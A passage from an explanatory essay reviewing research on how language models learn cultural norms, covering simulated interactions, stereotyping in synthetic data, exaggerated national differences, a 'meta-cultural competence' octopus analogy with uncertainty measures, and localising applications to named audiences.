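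The comparison with facts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because few people would expect information about Kung Pao chicken to help a model predict someone's social values. A fairer comparison would have trained one model on statements of norms and another on conversations that followed the same norms. Written norms can improve a model's advice by the usual tests, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *NORMCRAFT* when they trained one model to supply relevant norms to another.

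A later project comes closer to learning by trial and error. Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, had small models talk to a larger one that played a local person. The small model had a goal, such as getting the local to agree to something, and the local would grant it only if the small model respected an unstated norm. After each conversation, a judge gave a score of 1 for following the norm, 0 for partly following it and -1 for breaking it. The small model then wrote notes about what the norm might be, which it could consult when the same scene came up again.

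With these notes, all six models' average scores rose by 0.10 to 0.22. The best went from 0.13 to 0.34. Notes from earlier scenes also helped two models in new scenes, though only by 0.12 and 0.06. Updating the notes after every remark worked less well than waiting until the conversation ended. The notes often resembled the real norms even when a model's behavior remained poor, another gap between stating a norm and acting on it.

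The most informative test used invented norms, such as showing respect to children in all situations instead of to seniors. A model can't have learned these from descriptions of a real country, so any improvement had to come from the encounters. The best model's score rose from -0.42 to -0.03, but the test had only 15 scenes. The models also received a score after each encounter, an advantage that visitors to a country lack.

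### Whether simulation brings the stereotypes back

Simulated interaction can reproduce stereotypes because the models playing locals must learn local behavior from some source. In the 2025 project, some scenes came from the Cultural Atlas, and the role-playing model received national scores on dimensions such as individualism. In the 2026 project, the norms came from the Cultural Atlas and CultureBank. If a CultureBank record is wrong, a simulated local will enforce the mistake, and a learner that adapts perfectly will adopt it.

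One of the 2025 conversations shows how a description can present ordinary conduct as a national trait. A security guard in a Chinese shopping mall tells an older tourist where the restroom is and offers to take him there. A guard in many countries might do the same, but the note on his intention attributes the offer to respect that is "customary in Chinese culture". A model trained on the note learns to associate an employee's helpfulness with Chinese deference. The team warns that its synthetic data may contain stereotypes and caricatures.

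For the 2026 project, people from the five countries checked 100 scenes and judged 90 of them free of stereotyping. Most of the problems involved the roles of Japanese women. The reviewers did not check the conversations that followed, where a model could add its own stereotypes. In *CuriousTogether* (2026), for example, models assigned to Brazil mentioned their cultural background more than those assigned to any other country, often by bringing up coffee. The researchers treat such references as a sign that assigning countries makes the models differ meaningfully, but someone from Brazil might call them clichés.

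Simulated populations can also exaggerate national differences. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared simulated survey answers with real ones. When the prompt gave only a country, the simulated answers differed between countries 1.8 to 5 times as much as the real ones, perhaps partly because the models gave nearly everyone in a country the same answer. If 60 per cent of people in one country agree with a statement and 40 per cent do in another, a model that makes everyone agree in the first and nobody in the second gets both majorities right but turns a 20-point difference into a 100-point one. With detailed personal profiles, the differences shrank to between 14 and 59 per cent of their real size, perhaps because the researchers wrote the profiles without regard to country.

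Detailed profiles may not produce convincing individuals either. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), more than half of 1,200 simulated people failed from the start of their conversations to express the values assigned to them. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found simulated group chats more polite and uniform than human ones. Models this polite will rarely produce a reply like Patricia's, which is a problem for anyone who wants models to learn from disputes.

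### Noticing ignorance and asking

Even a model that learns a lot about five countries will have users from groups it has learned little about. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) argue in *Meta-Cultural Competence* that developers should therefore care less about how many cultures a model covers and more about how it handles an unfamiliar one. They adapt a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a highly intelligent octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages without knowing what the words refer to.

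In the new version, two pairs of friends use the cable, with each pair split between the islands. Each pair has its own shared past and way of talking. The octopus learns both patterns, cuts the cable and impersonates the people on one island without raising suspicion. Then another shipwreck strands a third pair of friends, one on each island. The newcomer on the island that receives the octopus's replies asks for his friend, but the octopus has never observed the two of them talking.

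Saha and colleagues prefer an octopus that notices the change in pattern, keeps the conversation going and learns the new pattern from as few messages as possible. If it instead replied that the friend isn't there, the newcomer would get no service. If it imitated the pairs it knows, the newcomer would soon find his friend incoherent. It could also reconnect the cable at fixed intervals to listen, which Saha and colleagues compare to training models on cultural datasets from time to time, but people do not arrive on a schedule.

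The analogy is awkward because the octopus is trying to avoid detection. A chatbot doesn't have to impersonate anyone's friend, so it can admit what it doesn't know. Saha and colleagues say a system should explain its current understanding of the user's culture and where that understanding may fall short, then find out what it needs with few questions. They call this explication and negotiation.

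It also needs what they call variational awareness, meaning that the model represents how much customs differ even if it hasn't learned each country's custom. In about two-thirds of countries, people drive on the right. A model asked which side people drive on, with no country given, should therefore be quite uncertain. On a scale where 0 is certainty and 1 is an even split between two answers, its uncertainty should be about 0.92. If the question specifies Kenya, the uncertainty should fall to nearly 0, provided the model has learned which side people drive on there.

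Saha and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B 25 questions about everyday customs, with and without the name of a country. Naming the country reduced the model's uncertainty on 48 per cent of the questions for India and the United States, 40 per cent for China and Kenya, and 24 per cent for Iran. On average, the model became less certain for every country except the United States. This suggests that it was too confident when the questions named no country, but the measure is hard to interpret, because a model with little information about Iran should become less certain when a question mentions the country.

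The experiment was a small demonstration and did not test whether a system can ask useful questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that memory and information about the user will help models adapt to that user's norms, but notes that there is little evidence for this so far.

The best argument for this approach is that no list can cover every group. Saha and colleagues count even dog lovers in Albuquerque as a culture, and they point out that almost everyone belongs to at least one group that the data barely represent. But asking users would burden some more than others. A system would have to question people from unfamiliar groups most, much as non-White users had to reveal more about themselves to get university recommendations that suited them. It would also have to accept their answers, and training a model to resist false norms can make it less likely to do so.

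### Naming the application and the audience

Zhou and colleagues suggest that many developers don't need a generally competent system. They recommend localisation, or adapting one application to a named audience and use. Software companies were selling programs in many languages long before machine translation worked well, because they only had to translate the text in each program. Similarly, an image generator can show the local currency without a broader understanding of the place.

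Their recipe has three parts. Developers specify what the application does, which limits the cultural knowledge it needs. They specify whom it serves, which forces them to choose openly whom to leave out. Developers who offer a website in "Spanish" have chosen one variety over others, even if they never discussed it. Finally, they decide how the system should behave toward its users, including when it should not adapt.

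Suppose a company makes an app for foreign visitors who take taxis in Tehran. The app needs to explain that a driver who refuses payment probably expects the passenger to insist, but it doesn't need to cover compliments or seating at meetings. The company can ask drivers what they expect and check whether visitors who use the app still leave without paying. A localised app may still rely on descriptions, but its developers can check them against conduct, which would be impractical for every custom in 75 countries.

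In health care, the audience need not be a nationality. Zhou and colleagues suggest that for a health-care chatbot, differences in how well patients understand medical information may matter more than where they come from. Developers can address those differences, for instance by having the chatbot explain a diagnosis in simpler words. A recipe app can reasonably suggest local substitutes for an ingredient, because a bad guess usually does little harm. But a medical chatbot that adapts to a patient's presumed culture could stereotype or stigmatise them, so Zhou and colleagues recommend cultural humility, which could mean asking patients about their circumstances, as Kleinman and Benson want doctors to do.

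Specifying how a system should behave also means deciding which human behavior it should imitate. Zhou and colleagues describe an AI-generated podcast in which one host mentions the old films "your grandma might watch". A human host could use the line to build rapport, but it doesn't work coming from a program that has no grandmother. The taarof test raises a similar problem, since it rewards a model for refusing coffee that it couldn't drink. Such refusals are useful in an app for practising Persian manners, but few people want a chatbot to refuse a compliment or an offer of help when they are trying to fix a spreadsheet.

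The obvious objection to localisation is that it sets the general problem aside. Zhou and colleagues accept this, since they offer localisation for more immediate goals and say that culturally competent systems are still far off. Localisation also does not remove variation within the audience, because visitors to Tehran differ from one another and so do drivers.

The objection matters most for general chatbots, which people use for recipes, medical questions and letters to their landlords, sometimes in one conversation. Even if a developer wrote separate rules for each use and audience, the chatbot would still have to work out which rules applied to the person it was talking to, and that requires the discernment that localisation was supposed to make unnecessary.
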